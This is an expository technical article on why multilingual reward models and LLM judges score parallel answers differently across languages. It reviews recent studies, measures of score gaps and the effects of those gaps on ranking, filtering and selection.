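# Training reward models and AI judges to score the same answer alike in every language

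## Reward models, judges and the same answer in two languages

A large language model can answer the same question in English, Hindi or Yoruba, and anyone who builds or compares such models has to tell good answers from bad ones in each language. Human raters are slow, expensive and, for many languages, hard to find, so other models now do much of the grading. A *reward model* is trained on human or AI preferences and gives a response a single number. A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to write a score or verdict on a response. *Evaluator* means either one where the difference does not matter.

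Evaluators often give different scores to *parallel responses*, which are versions of one response in two or more languages, meant to say the same thing. The difference between those scores is the *score gap*. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found gaps of up to about half a point on a five-point scale in judges' average scores. Consistency training teaches an evaluator to give parallel responses the same score or verdict. The evaluator must still rank better responses above worse ones, since it could produce equal scores just by giving every response the same score.

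### From text to number

A reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that returns a single number, then train the model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, assembled 86,000 such examples from five English datasets and used them to fine-tune two multilingual models of three billion parameters. To score responses, Zhou and colleagues gave each reward model a two-turn conversation containing only the user's instruction and the response, with no rubric or stated scale. The resulting score has no unit or natural zero. On one set of English safety prompts, the median score from one of their reward models was about −22.

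Zhou and colleagues told the judge to reply with a whole number from 1 to 5 and no explanation, so that a program can read the digit out of the reply. Five levels make a coarse scale, but there are ways to get finer scores. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability of each, for judges with open weights, and took the mean of ten sampled digits for closed judges. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) tested two ordinary judges alongside Jev, a "decision model" that writes no text and directly outputs the probabilities of the possible verdicts.

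The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces the term "LLM-as-a-judge" to Zheng and colleagues in 2023. They reported that in English, the strongest models matched human judgment more than 80% of the time.

A judge can score one response or compare two. When it compares two, the order in which it reads them can affect its choice. When Liu and colleagues swapped the order, the judge Qwen3.8-27B picked the same response both times in only 76.6% of pairs, compared with 94.6% for GPT-6.1. A typical reward model scores each response separately, so order has no effect. The score of the better response minus the score of the worse one is the *margin*. A judge's comparison ranks two responses without indicating whether either is good. A score is meant to indicate how good a response is, but it does so across languages only if a given score represents the same quality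 in each language.

### Why the usual training loss ignores the level

Most reward models learn from pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 model of paired comparisons. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective for reward models trained on pairwise preferences. For one pair it is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

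Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the rater preferred, and y_l is the other response. r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives response y to prompt x. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The expression in brackets is the margin. Its sigmoid is the model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer y_w, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A margin of 0 means even odds and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 lowers the loss to 0.13, and a margin of −2, where the model scores y_l higher than y_w, raises it to 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs.

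Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Suppose both responses answer the same prompt in the same language, and the model adds a constant b to every score in that language. The margin becomes (r(x, y_w) + b) − (r(x, y_l) + b), and b drops out:

| Language | Better response | Worse response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Hindi, every score raised by 3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

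The worse Hindi answer now outscores the better English one by 1.5 points, but the loss is the same as it would be without the shift. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prove more generally that a term shared by all responses to a prompt, whatever its source, doesn't change the loss, the ranking or the accuracy on pairs. Such a term can come from the language the responses have in common. The 3 points in the table are a *language offset*, the part of the score gap that is the same for every item in a language.

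Bradley-Terry scores are determined only up to a constant, because adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the constant by requiring all scores to sum to zero. One such constraint is enough when any item can be compared with any other, as players can in a league. In preference data for reward models, responses are compared only with other responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. Constraining the sum of all scores would therefore not fix the offset between scores for Hindi prompts and scores for English ones.

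A language's offset cancels only when it is the same for both responses. If Hindi adds 3 points to one response and 1 point to its rival, the margin changes, and so does the loss. The offset also remains when the two responses are in different languages. A reward model trained by regression to reproduce ratings instead of rankings is penalized for scoring at the wrong level, so a score of 5.0 against a rating of 2.0 gives a squared error of 9. That penalty helps across languages only if raters in both languages used the scale the same way.

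So the loss explains how an offset can survive training, but not where it comes from. Zhou and colleagues also found significant language effects in prompted judges, whose digits do not come from a Bradley-Terry score. They found them too in URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list as trained on ratings of single responses.

Reward models are usually tested on *within-language accuracy*, which is how often an evaluator ranks the better of two responses in the same language higher. English preference data transfers well by this measure. Of the Llama-based reward models that Hong and colleagues trained, the one that saw only English pairs ranked Spanish responses correctly 79.3% of the time, against 75.0% for the one trained on Spanish translations of the same pairs. But adding a constant to all of a model's Spanish scores would not change its accuracy, so this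 test, like the loss, cannot detect such a shift.

### Three languages in one evaluation

"The same answer in another language" is ambiguous. An AI judge receives a prompt, a response and instructions that include the rubric, and the language of each can change independently. A reward model gets no instructions, so only the languages of the prompt and response can change.

Zhou and colleagues gave their Hindi judge instructions, a prompt and a response that were all in Hindi. A gap between Hindi and English therefore reflects the combined effect of all three changes and can't be attributed to the response's language alone.

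Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested the effect of instruction language alone. They gave four open-weight judges the same texts, mostly human-written references, once with English instructions and once with the instructions, rubric and score definitions translated into the language of the text. On a scale of 1 to 5, translation raised the mean score from Gemma 3 27B by 0.83. It lowered the mean from Aya Expanse 32B by 0.32, with a drop of 2.16 in Yoruba, and the means from two Qwen judges by 0.20 and 0.10. The size of the Gemma increase is somewhat doubtful, because that judge scored unusually low under the plain English instructions and native speakers had checked the translated instructions for only some of the languages. But since the scores moved in opposite directions, a single correction for instruction language probably wouldn't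 suit every judge.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Jev and found almost no effect. Translating the instructions lowered its balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on correct and on incorrect answers) from 89.39% to 89.21% across 22 languages, and they recommend English instructions by default. Both results can be right, because the two groups used different judges and measured different things. Mehrabi and colleagues measured how high the scores were, while Liu and colleagues measured how often the verdicts were correct, and a judge can give higher scores without getting many more yes-or-no questions wrong.

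*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports exploratory checks of how a response's language affects its grade on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading rubrics in English. English responses to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish responses did, and translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the average grade of the Spanish responses. Part of the apparent preference for English may therefore be a preference for responses in the rubric's language.

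Telling the judge to disregard language is apparently not enough. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) explicitly instructed the judge not to favour any language unless it was directly relevant, but verdicts on Chinese and language-switched answers remained unstable.

### What "parallel" leaves out

Parallel responses nearly always come from translation. Zhou and colleagues used M-RewardBench, which consists of professional human translations of an English benchmark into 22 languages. Hong and colleagues used machine translation to make four parallel versions of their English training data. In both cases, the English side of an English–Hindi or English–Korean pair is the source and the other side is a translation, so a score gap between them can reflect the effects of translation as well as the language.

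*Translationese* means the traces that translation leaves in a text, such as wording and word order carried over from the source. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) separates its effect from that of language by keeping the language fixed. A judge compares a human-written text with a version machine-translated into another language and back, and sees the pair in both orders. The paper measures bias as the share of verdicts that favour the machine's version, counting only verdicts that stay the same in both orders. Whether an evaluator should react to traces of translation depends on the rubric. One rubric that Liu and colleagues used for summaries includes signs of translation among the things to consider when rating how acceptable the text would be to a native speaker.

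Languages also differ in *resource level*, meaning how much text in a language was available for training models. Nobody outside the developers knows the true amounts, so researchers use estimates that can classify the same language differently. Zhou and colleagues used each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and classed Hindi and Persian as lower-resource. A table in the same paper, with classes taken from M-RewardBench, lists both as high-resource, along with English. Mehrabi and colleagues sorted their 27 languages into four tiers, with Persian in the second. The term "low-resource languages" may therefore cover different languages in different papers.

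### Consistent is not the same as accurate

A judge that gives every response 3 out of 5 is perfectly consistent across languages but useless, because it cannot rank any response above another. Similarly, a reward model that always returned the same number would have a margin of zero on every pair and a loss stuck at 0.69. The reward model in the table above, by contrast, ranks both pairs correctly but is inconsistent by 3 points. Accuracy, which means agreement with human ratings or known right answers, therefore needs to be measured separately from consistency.

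Liu and colleagues measured both accuracy and consistency with English on the same items. They took multiple-choice questions in 23 languages, paired each with a right or wrong answer, and asked the judge whether the answer was correct. Any verdict that differed from the English one therefore either introduced an error or corrected one. For Jev in low-resource languages, 10.5% of verdicts were right in English but wrong in the other language, and 1.4% were the reverse. Making every verdict copy the English one would have corrected the 10.5% but made the 1.4% wrong. Exam questions are also an easy case, since the right option is the same in every language.

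On looser tasks, a judge can score consistently across languages without scoring accurately. When Mehrabi and colleagues compared prompting strategies, asking the judge to reason step by step gave the steadiest scores across languages, but assigning it an expert role gave the best agreement with human raters. They conclude that "score stability does not imply evaluation validity". The conclusion is sound, but this contrast is weak evidence for it because they did not test step-by-step reasoning on translation, the only task with human ratings outside English.

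An evaluator that scored answers accurately on an absolute scale would also score them consistently across languages if translation lost nothing. But if the Hindi version of an answer is clumsier than the English one, an accurate evaluator gives it a lower score, while a consistent evaluator gives both versions the same score.

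## The score gap and how it is measured

For one answer, the score gap is the score of the Hindi version minus the score of the English version. When an evaluator scores hundreds of answers in twenty languages, researchers have to condense thousands of these differences into a few numbers, and the numbers they choose affect what they find. Few researchers have tried to do this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* counted 650 papers on language models as judges in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, and only 33 dealt with multilingual or low-resource settings.

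### Four measures and their blind spots

An evaluator gives response i in language ℓ the score s(i, ℓ). The *mean gap* between ℓ and English is the average of s(i, ℓ) − s(i, English) over all the responses tested. It estimates the language offset in the evaluator's units.

A reward model's scores have no natural unit, so a gap of 3 may be large for one model and trivial for another. Dividing the mean gap by the *within-language standard deviation* puts models on a common scale. This standard deviation is roughly how far a response's score typically is from the average for its language.

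The *acceptance rate* of a language is the share of its responses that score above a fixed threshold. The *acceptance-rate gap* is the highest rate among the languages minus the lowest.

*Agreement beyond chance* compares verdicts on individual responses. The usual statistic is kappa:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is how often the evaluator gives the same verdict on the same response in two languages. P_e is how often the verdicts would match if the evaluator chose them at random in the same overall proportions. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

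Suppose an evaluator gives four English responses, two bad and two good, the scores 1, 2, 4 and 5, and accepts anything above 2.8. The average margin between good and bad is 3. Its scores for the Hindi versions could differ in at least three ways:

| Hindi scores | Mean gap | Gap ÷ standard deviation | Acceptance-rate gap | κ (accept or reject) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted: 2, 3, 5, 6 | +1 | 0.63 | 25 points | 0.47 | 3 |
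| Compressed: 2, 2.5, 3.5, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Scrambled: 4, 2, 1, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the shifted scores contain a pure language offset. Compression raises the scores of bad responses and lowers those of good ones, but none of the four measures detects this. A researcher who tested only the two bad responses would find a mean gap of +0.75 and might conclude that the evaluator favors Hindi. The scrambled scores show *language-by-item variation*, the part of the score gap that differs from item to item. These differences cancel in the averages, and only kappa and the margin reveal them.

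The measures have other weaknesses. Compression shrinks the standard deviation, so dividing by it makes the same mean gap look larger. An acceptance-rate gap depends on how many responses lie near the threshold. Because it compares the languages with the highest and lowest rates, it also tends to grow with the number of languages, even when the differences are due to chance. Ordinary kappa doesn't account for the size or direction of a disagreement, so a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. You can't determine from any of the four measures which language's score was right.

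### Half a point on a five-point scale

Zhou and colleagues made the broadest measurement of the gap in score levels. They used four prompted judges and four reward models to score English responses and their translations into 22 languages. The counts in their tables work out to 100 responses per language in each of four categories: ordinary chat, chat designed to be hard to judge, safety and reasoning.

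Averaged over the four judges and all categories, Hindi responses scored highest at 3.71 and Italian responses lowest at 3.20, which is the half-point gap. English averaged 3.25, close to the bottom. Hindi is something of an outlier, since the next language, Greek, averaged 3.51, and without Hindi the range would be 0.31.

Averaging over judges also hides larger gaps in individual judges, which favor different languages. On the hard chat responses, Llama 3.1 70B gave Korean responses an average score of 4.15 and English ones 3.01. M-Prometheus, the only one of the eight evaluators trained specifically for multilingual evaluation, gave Arabic safety responses 1.67 and English ones 2.43. On reasoning, it scored English highest of the 23 languages.

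The reward models agreed more on which languages score highest and lowest. After Zhou and colleagues standardised the scores, Greek had the highest average at +0.54 and English the lowest at −0.54. This gap of about 1 does not seem to be measured in standard deviations of individual responses. For the reward model URM-LLaMA, the 92 averages in their table (23 languages times four categories) have a standard deviation of about 1, which could not happen if the unit were the spread of individual responses.

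Their significance tests give a better idea of the size of the gap. Each test yields an F statistic, which compares the variance between language averages with the variance within languages. With about 400 responses per language, the square root of F/400 shows how far a language's average typically is from the overall average, in within-language standard deviations. This distance is about 0.08 for the judge Aya Expanse and 0.27 for the reward model Skywork-LLaMA, the evaluator with the strongest language effect. These ratios are somewhat low because the spread within a language includes differences between categories. Within single categories, language alone explained between 0.7% and 16.5% of the variance in reward scores.

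So language affects the score much less than the response does, but a small shift can still change many decisions. If scores follow a bell curve and the acceptance threshold is the median, a language that scores 0.54 standard deviations above average has about 71% of its responses accepted, and a language equally far below average has about 29%.

The measured gaps in acceptance are about that large. Zhou and colleagues set a threshold for each reward model and category at the median score of a held-out sample and applied it to every language. The gap between the most and least accepted languages was 20.1 points for reasoning, 33.8 for chat, 36.9 for safety and 43.0 for hard chat. These are apparently averages over the four reward models, because Skywork-LLaMA had a 44-point gap in safety, accepting 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones. One of those responses went along with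 the false premise of the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" It scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

Across the 23 languages, the reward models tended to give higher scores to answers in languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81. (A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the two orderings are exact opposites.) The linear correlation was weaker, at −0.58, and the association was looser for the judges. One exception was Indonesian, which M-RewardBench classes as a mid-resource language but which tied with Chinese for the second-lowest reward score.

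Zhou and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across evaluators. That is fair for the languages at the top and bottom of the reward models' rankings, but the pattern is less consistent for the judges than they describe. They place Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic in the top quarter for nearly every evaluator, but Hebrew is seventh and Arabic ninth in the judges' overall averages. Correlations between two evaluators' language averages reached 0.59 for two reward models built on the same Llama model, and were near zero for some pairs from different families. An offset estimated for one evaluator would therefore be a poor guide to another's.

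### Does accuracy really miss it?

The most far-reaching claim based on this data is that within-language accuracy doesn't reveal the bias, because evaluators stay above 90% accuracy while their scores drift. The Bradley-Terry formula shows that accuracy cannot detect a constant offset. But the 90% figure doesn't match the accuracy table in the same paper. When accuracy is averaged over chat and safety, only the reward model BTRM-Qwen exceeds 90%, at 90.9%. The other seven evaluators range from 80.0% to 88.5%.

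Even these figures overstate the judges' accuracy, because Zhou and colleagues counted a pair as correct even when both responses got the same score. A judge that gave every response a 3 would get 100%. Ties are common for judges, which have only five possible scores, and rare for reward models.

Accuracy also varies by language, sometimes by a lot. URM-LLaMA ranked 97% of English chat pairs correctly but only 56% of Hebrew ones, where guessing would get 50%. Its Hebrew chat scores were also among the highest it gave. An accuracy test would have revealed the poor ranking, but not that the scores were too high for a shared threshold. The paper's strongest evidence for a score gap that accuracy doesn't reveal comes from pairs of languages with accuracy above 95% in both, where acceptance rates still differed by up to 34 points.

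The paper's second claim, that the bias persists at the frontier, rests on two judges: GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. Neither was near the frontier when the paper came out in July 2026. On safety and hard chat, each model's average scores differed between languages by 0.55 to 1.28 points, and acceptance rates differed by 14 to 33 percentage points. Hindi and Hebrew were again among the most leniently scored languages, and English was among the three most strictly scored in every test. This is good evidence that the gap isn't peculiar to the original eight evaluators, but it doesn't show whether the best current judges have it.

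### Generosity or compression?

More importantly, the paper's appendix shows that Zhou and colleagues compared scores using only the rejected response from each preference pair. Their reason was that rejected responses have more widely spread scores and reach the top of the scale less often. They must have scored the preferred responses too, since measuring accuracy requires both, but they don't report the preferred responses' average scores by language.

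With only rejected responses, two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose the score in a lower-resource language is

c + k(s − c) + b

where s is the English score, b is an offset, c is the point towards which scores shrink, and k is the amount of spread that survives, with k = 1 meaning no compression. The gap from English is then b + (1 − k)(c − s). A rejected response that scores 2 in English and 2.5 in Hindi could have gained half a point from an offset (b = 0.5, k = 1). It could equally have gained it from compression towards 3 (b = 0, k = 0.5). The two explanations part company on a good response. If it scores 4.5 in English, the offset predicts 5.0 in Hindi and compression predicts 3.75.

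*MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) includes almost exactly this check. One part of the benchmark contains the same material in 122 languages, built from human translations of a reading-comprehension test. The prompt asks for an example of such a test. The good response is a real one, with a passage, a question and answer choices that belong together. The bad response mixes passages, questions and answers from different tests, shuffled the same way in every language, so it makes no sense. Each language has 50 items.

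They plotted the average scores of good and bad responses separately for the judges GPT-4 and Prometheus 2, and for the version of Skywork-LLaMA that Zhou and colleagues later tested. In lower-resource languages, all three scored bad responses higher and good responses lower, so both averages moved towards the middle.

This compression explains why a study of rejected responses alone could find generous scoring. Some of Zhou and colleagues' own figures are also consistent with it. The standard deviation of reward scores was highest in English, at 5.92, and lowest in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, at about 4.7. Most of the reward models were also less accurate on chat in Hebrew, Greek and Hindi than in English.

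But I doubt whether compression is the whole story, and the judges' chat scores are the reason.

Rejected chat responses averaged 3.72 in English. Compression towards 3, the middle of the scale, would have lowered that average in other languages, but in Hindi it was 4.14. Compression could still explain the rise if scores move towards the judge's usual score, which for Aya Expanse is well above 4. Otherwise, there must also be an offset that raises the Hindi scores.

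The two studies also cover different languages. Most of the 122 languages in MM-Eval have far less text on the web than any of the 23 in M-RewardBench, so an evaluator may be unable to read some of them. Son and colleagues found signs of this in Prometheus 2's explanations. It scored a good response 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it described the question as unconnected to the passage. It scored a shuffled response 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where it praised how well the passage supported the question. Such failures lower the average score for good responses and raise it for bad ones, even if no single score lies in the middle.

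Son and colleagues defined a Language Consistency Index to measure the effect. For each language, they subtracted the average score of the bad responses from that of the good ones and divided this margin by the largest margin in any language. The index is the average of the results. Margins of 4, 3 and 1 in three languages give (1 + 0.75 + 0.25)/3, or 0.67. Proprietary judges reached about 0.8 or more, while open judges and reward models generally did not exceed 0.6. The index does not measure the language offset, since an evaluator that raised every Hindi score by two points would keep the same margins. Zhou and colleagues were looking for that offset and could not detect the compression that the index measures.

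### Uncertainty as a cause

Why would an evaluator score unfamiliar languages higher at all? Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model which is unsure what good text looks like in a language holds the response to a looser standard. To test this, they measured how surprising each response was to the language model underlying each reward model. For every token (a word or piece of a word), they took the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it, and then summed over the response:

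NLL = −Σ log P(token | instruction and preceding tokens)

Languages with a higher average NLL had higher average reward scores, with a rank correlation of +0.81 across the pooled reward models. For individual models and categories, the correlation averaged only 0.38 and ranged from −0.66 to +0.86.

The sum is an awkward measure of uncertainty because it is hard to distinguish from a count of tokens. Under URM-LLaMA's underlying model, the sum averaged 9,441 for Hebrew responses and 3,603 for English ones, but the averages per token were almost identical, at 33.97 and 33.52. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the model splitting Hebrew into many more tokens. Zhou and colleagues prefer the sum for this reason, arguing that dividing by the token count cancels the signal.

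The per-token values are also strangely high. Guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would give about 11.8, so a value above 30 suggests a problem in the calculation. The Gemma-based reward model's sums for the same responses were far more plausible, between 559 and 954, and still correlated with score at +0.51.

Uncertainty also correlates with higher scores when it is measured without token probabilities. URM-LLaMA predicts five attributes of a response, and languages in which those predictions differed more had higher scores (a correlation of +0.73). For two of the judges, Zhou and colleagues sampled five reasoned judgments per response and measured how much their meanings varied. This variation correlated with score at +0.68 and +0.65 across languages, but only at +0.19 and +0.24 across individual responses.

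Uncertainty does not explain all of the score gap between languages. Adding the identity of the language to a prediction of reward scores from NLL improved the prediction significantly in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category. A further test compared responses within each language. If uncertainty about a text raised its score, the more surprising responses should outscore the less surprising ones. They mostly did on reasoning, but on hard chat URM-LLaMA gave the more surprising responses lower scores in all 23 languages.

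These regressions include no term for the individual response, even though the data are parallel and would allow one. A long, complicated answer has a high NLL in every language, so its length and content can affect the estimate along with the model's uncertainty. The analysis does support the claim that something about the language as a whole shifts the score, beyond the difficulty of particular texts, but it doesn't identify the cause. The study didn't vary an evaluator's uncertainty while keeping the language fixed, so the idea of a looser standard remains a conjecture.

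### Agreement on individual verdicts

Average scores can't show whether an evaluator treats the same answer alike in two languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) treats each language as a separate rater and calculates Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters. The study tested five judges on question answering, school mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue, in 25 languages altogether. The judges received English instructions and gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a grade from 1 to 5.

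The abstract reports an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values in the main table average only 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was generally the most consistent judge, with a best result of 0.54 on summaries. Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, had no clear advantage, and larger versions of Qwen 2.5 were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones. Agreement with English was weakest in low-resource languages. For Llama 3.3 on mathematics in Telugu, kappa was 0.002, which is no better than chance.

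A low kappa in Fu and Liu's results does not necessarily mean that a judge's verdicts often differed between languages. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is very high when a judge accepts nearly every answer. A good judge should do so here, because Fu and Liu used only reference answers, all of them supposed to be correct. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers in the question-answering set, so two languages would agree by chance on about 95.4% of them. Its kappa of 0.14 implies that they actually agreed on about 96.1%. GPT-4o had a higher kappa of 0.54 on summaries, but it accepted only 65.57% of them, and two languages agreed on about 79%.

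Kappa still has some use, since it correctly reflects that GPT-3.5's few rejections were scattered over different answers in different languages. But a low kappa on a set of correct answers is a poor guide to how often a user would get an inconsistent verdict, and the design could not show whether the judges were too lenient towards wrong answers.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites four earlier papers, including Fu and Liu's, for the finding that judges give single responses lower scores in low-resource languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found the reverse with rejected responses. The choice of correct answers may also explain at least part of this apparent contradiction, because if scores are compressed, good answers should score lower and bad ones higher.

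### When the two languages meet

In all of these results, the evaluator scored responses one at a time. Zhou, Luo and colleagues put two languages into the same comparison. They took 11,478 multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages and showed seven judges a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. They told the judges to ignore the language of the answers and required them to pick one answer. Every judge except GPT-5.1 saw the pairs in both orders.

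Their measure of English preference is the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is the English one minus its accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language. A judge with no preference would score zero. With questions in English, most judges preferred the English answer for most languages. With questions in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always preferred the English answer, M-Prometheus almost always preferred the answer in the other language, and several judges' preferences varied by language.

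Familiarity explains only part of the gap. The judges tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its tokens are on average, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. For M-Prometheus, taking language into account as well as perplexity improved the prediction of its preferences most in low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

The evidence for an English preference is weaker when a judge may call a tie. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* tested four judges on 419 pairs of responses, in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Changing the language reversed between 10.7% and 14.4% of the preferences the judges gave in English, and every judge was most accurate in English. But when the two answers were translations of each other, the judges mostly declared a tie, and their remaining verdicts favoured Chinese more often than English. This suggests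 that some of the English preference in the other study comes from forcing the judge to choose. Chinese is a high-resource language, so the result is not evidence about low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

How, then, can a lower-resource answer score higher alone and lose a direct comparison? The prompt is one possible reason. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored a Hindi answer, the question was in Hindi as well. In a mixed comparison, both answers respond to the same question, often an English one. For a reward model r, with question x and answer y, it is perfectly possible that

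r(x in Hindi, y in Hindi) > r(x in English, y in English)

and also that

r(x in English, y in Hindi) < r(x in English, y in English).

The first inequality describes a generous score for a Hindi conversation, and the second describes a penalty many users would endorse, for answering an English question in Hindi. M-Prometheus's results fit this account, since it favoured the language of the question in both conditions. Aya Expanse's results do not, since it favoured English even when the question was in another language.

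A judge can also behave differently because it sees both answers at once. When it scores a Hindi answer alone, it may apply whatever standard it has for Hindi. When it compares that answer with an English one, it has to apply a single standard to both, so any leniency towards Hindi disappears and the judge's greater ease with English can lead it to prefer the English answer. Compression alone would not produce this preference. If Hindi scores move equally towards the middle from both sides, a correct Hindi answer's lead over a wrong English one shrinks by as much as a correct English answer's lead over a wrong Hindi one.

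Both patterns can occur in one model. Aya Expanse gave rejected Hindi responses a higher average score than rejected English ones in all four of Zhou, Resck and colleagues' categories, yet it preferred English in nearly all of the other study's direct comparisons. But the two studies used different texts and prompts, and neither scored the same material both singly and in mixed-language pairs.

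## When a score gap changes outcomes and when it cancels

Suppose a model gives four answers to one prompt. Two are in language A, with true qualities of 3 and 2, and two are in language B, with true qualities of 2 and 1. An evaluator scores the A answers correctly but adds 1.5 points to anything in B, so the B answers get 3.5 and 2.5. Whether this language offset does harm depends on how the scores are used.

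| Use of the scores | Does the offset matter? | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers in one language | No | The better answer ranks first in both A and B |
| Accepting scores above 2.4 | Yes | The B answer of quality 1 passes and the A answer of quality 2 fails |
| Picking the best answer in any language | Yes | A B answer of quality 2 beats the A answer of quality 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the four answers | Only because they mix languages | Training favours B, although its answers are worse |

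### Ranking answers in one language

When both answers are in the same language, the offset applies to both and their order doesn't change. Reward models often make this kind of comparison, as in best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A developer who only compares answers to the same prompt in the same language gains nothing by removing the offset, and adding a consistency penalty to the training loss might reduce accuracy.

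Early research on reward models across languages kept to this use. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve a model's output in another. They tested summaries in six languages and dialogue in three. In the best case, human raters preferred the improved output to the original model's more than 70% of the time. A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language.

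Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to exploit the quirks of a reward model in its own language, such as high scores for certain words, but rarely produces the words that would exploit a reward model in another language. Their evidence is thin, because word counts alone explained 65% of the variance in a reward model's scores in its own language and 63% in other languages.

Hong and colleagues reported that English reward models beat target-language ones by 3–4% on average in within-language accuracy. Much of that lead came from reasoning tasks, which include math and code. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model scored 26.7 points higher than the Chinese-trained one on reasoning but 14.0 points lower on chat. Without the reasoning tasks, the Chinese-trained models were 2 to 3 points better on average. The target-language models were also trained on machine translations,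 so the comparison is weak evidence about models trained on preferences collected from native speakers.

They also tested the reward models by using them to train Qwen2.5-7B. For each prompt, a reward model scored four responses in one language, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair. Training with the English reward model raised Qwen's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by up to 11.8 percentage points, and the result was never more than 1.5 points below that of a target-language reward model.

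The transfer studies compared only answers in the same language, so their reward models could have had large offsets without affecting the results. Later, Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured such offsets, and other researchers found that rankings can also change with the language. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% on English answer pairs to 72.8% on their Chinese versions, and DeepSeek's fell from 90.5% to 87.8%, counting a tie as half right.

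An offset can't explain those drops, so they must come from changes that affect the two answers differently, such as language-by-item variation. The argument that ranking needs no consistency term therefore applies only to the offset. A penalty on score differences might improve rankings if it reduced the item-level variation and the English scores were more accurate.

### Passing a fixed threshold

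If a filter accepts every score above t, a response in language B only needs true quality above t − b, where b is the offset.

The effect of the offset depends on how strict the filter is. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the offset raises B's scores by half a standard deviation. With the threshold at language A's median, the filter accepts 50% of A responses and 69% of B responses. If it accepts only the top 5% of A responses, it accepts about 13% of B responses. The second gap is smaller in percentage points, but B responses pass two and a half times as often as A responses.

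Zhou, Resck and colleagues infer from their acceptance-rate gaps that harmful content in lower-resource languages would pass safety filters more easily. That follows if a filter applies one threshold across languages to scores like these. But they did not test a deployed filter, and they set their threshold at the median, which a real filter probably would not do. Their gaps of up to 43 points therefore do not estimate how much more harmful content would get through.

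### Choosing among candidates in several languages

Picking the best answer from several languages requires comparable scores, since a score offset between languages can decide which answer wins. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-L*, built a system that does this for school mathematics. They call the evaluator a cross-lingual outcome reward model, but they trained it on correctness labels instead of preferences. They had three language models solve problems that Google Translate had translated into eight languages, and labelled each solution by its final answer. They then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 88,000 solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

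At test time, a model solved each problem once in each of the eight languages, and the evaluator picked the solution with the highest probability. For comparison, the same evaluator picked the best of eight solutions within a single language. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Best of 8 in one language, averaged over languages | Best across 8 languages | Best of 8 in English |
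|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 73.3 | 83.2 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 84.0 | 90.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 76.4 | 87.6 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| Phi-3 7B | 79.5 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.3 | 77.2 | 83.2 |

Choosing across languages beats the single-language average by about 10 points, but that average includes some very weak results, such as Aya Expanse's 37.2% in Thai. Choosing among eight English solutions did better than choosing across languages for all six models. However, Rajaee and colleagues report that mixing languages beats English when only a few solutions are sampled.

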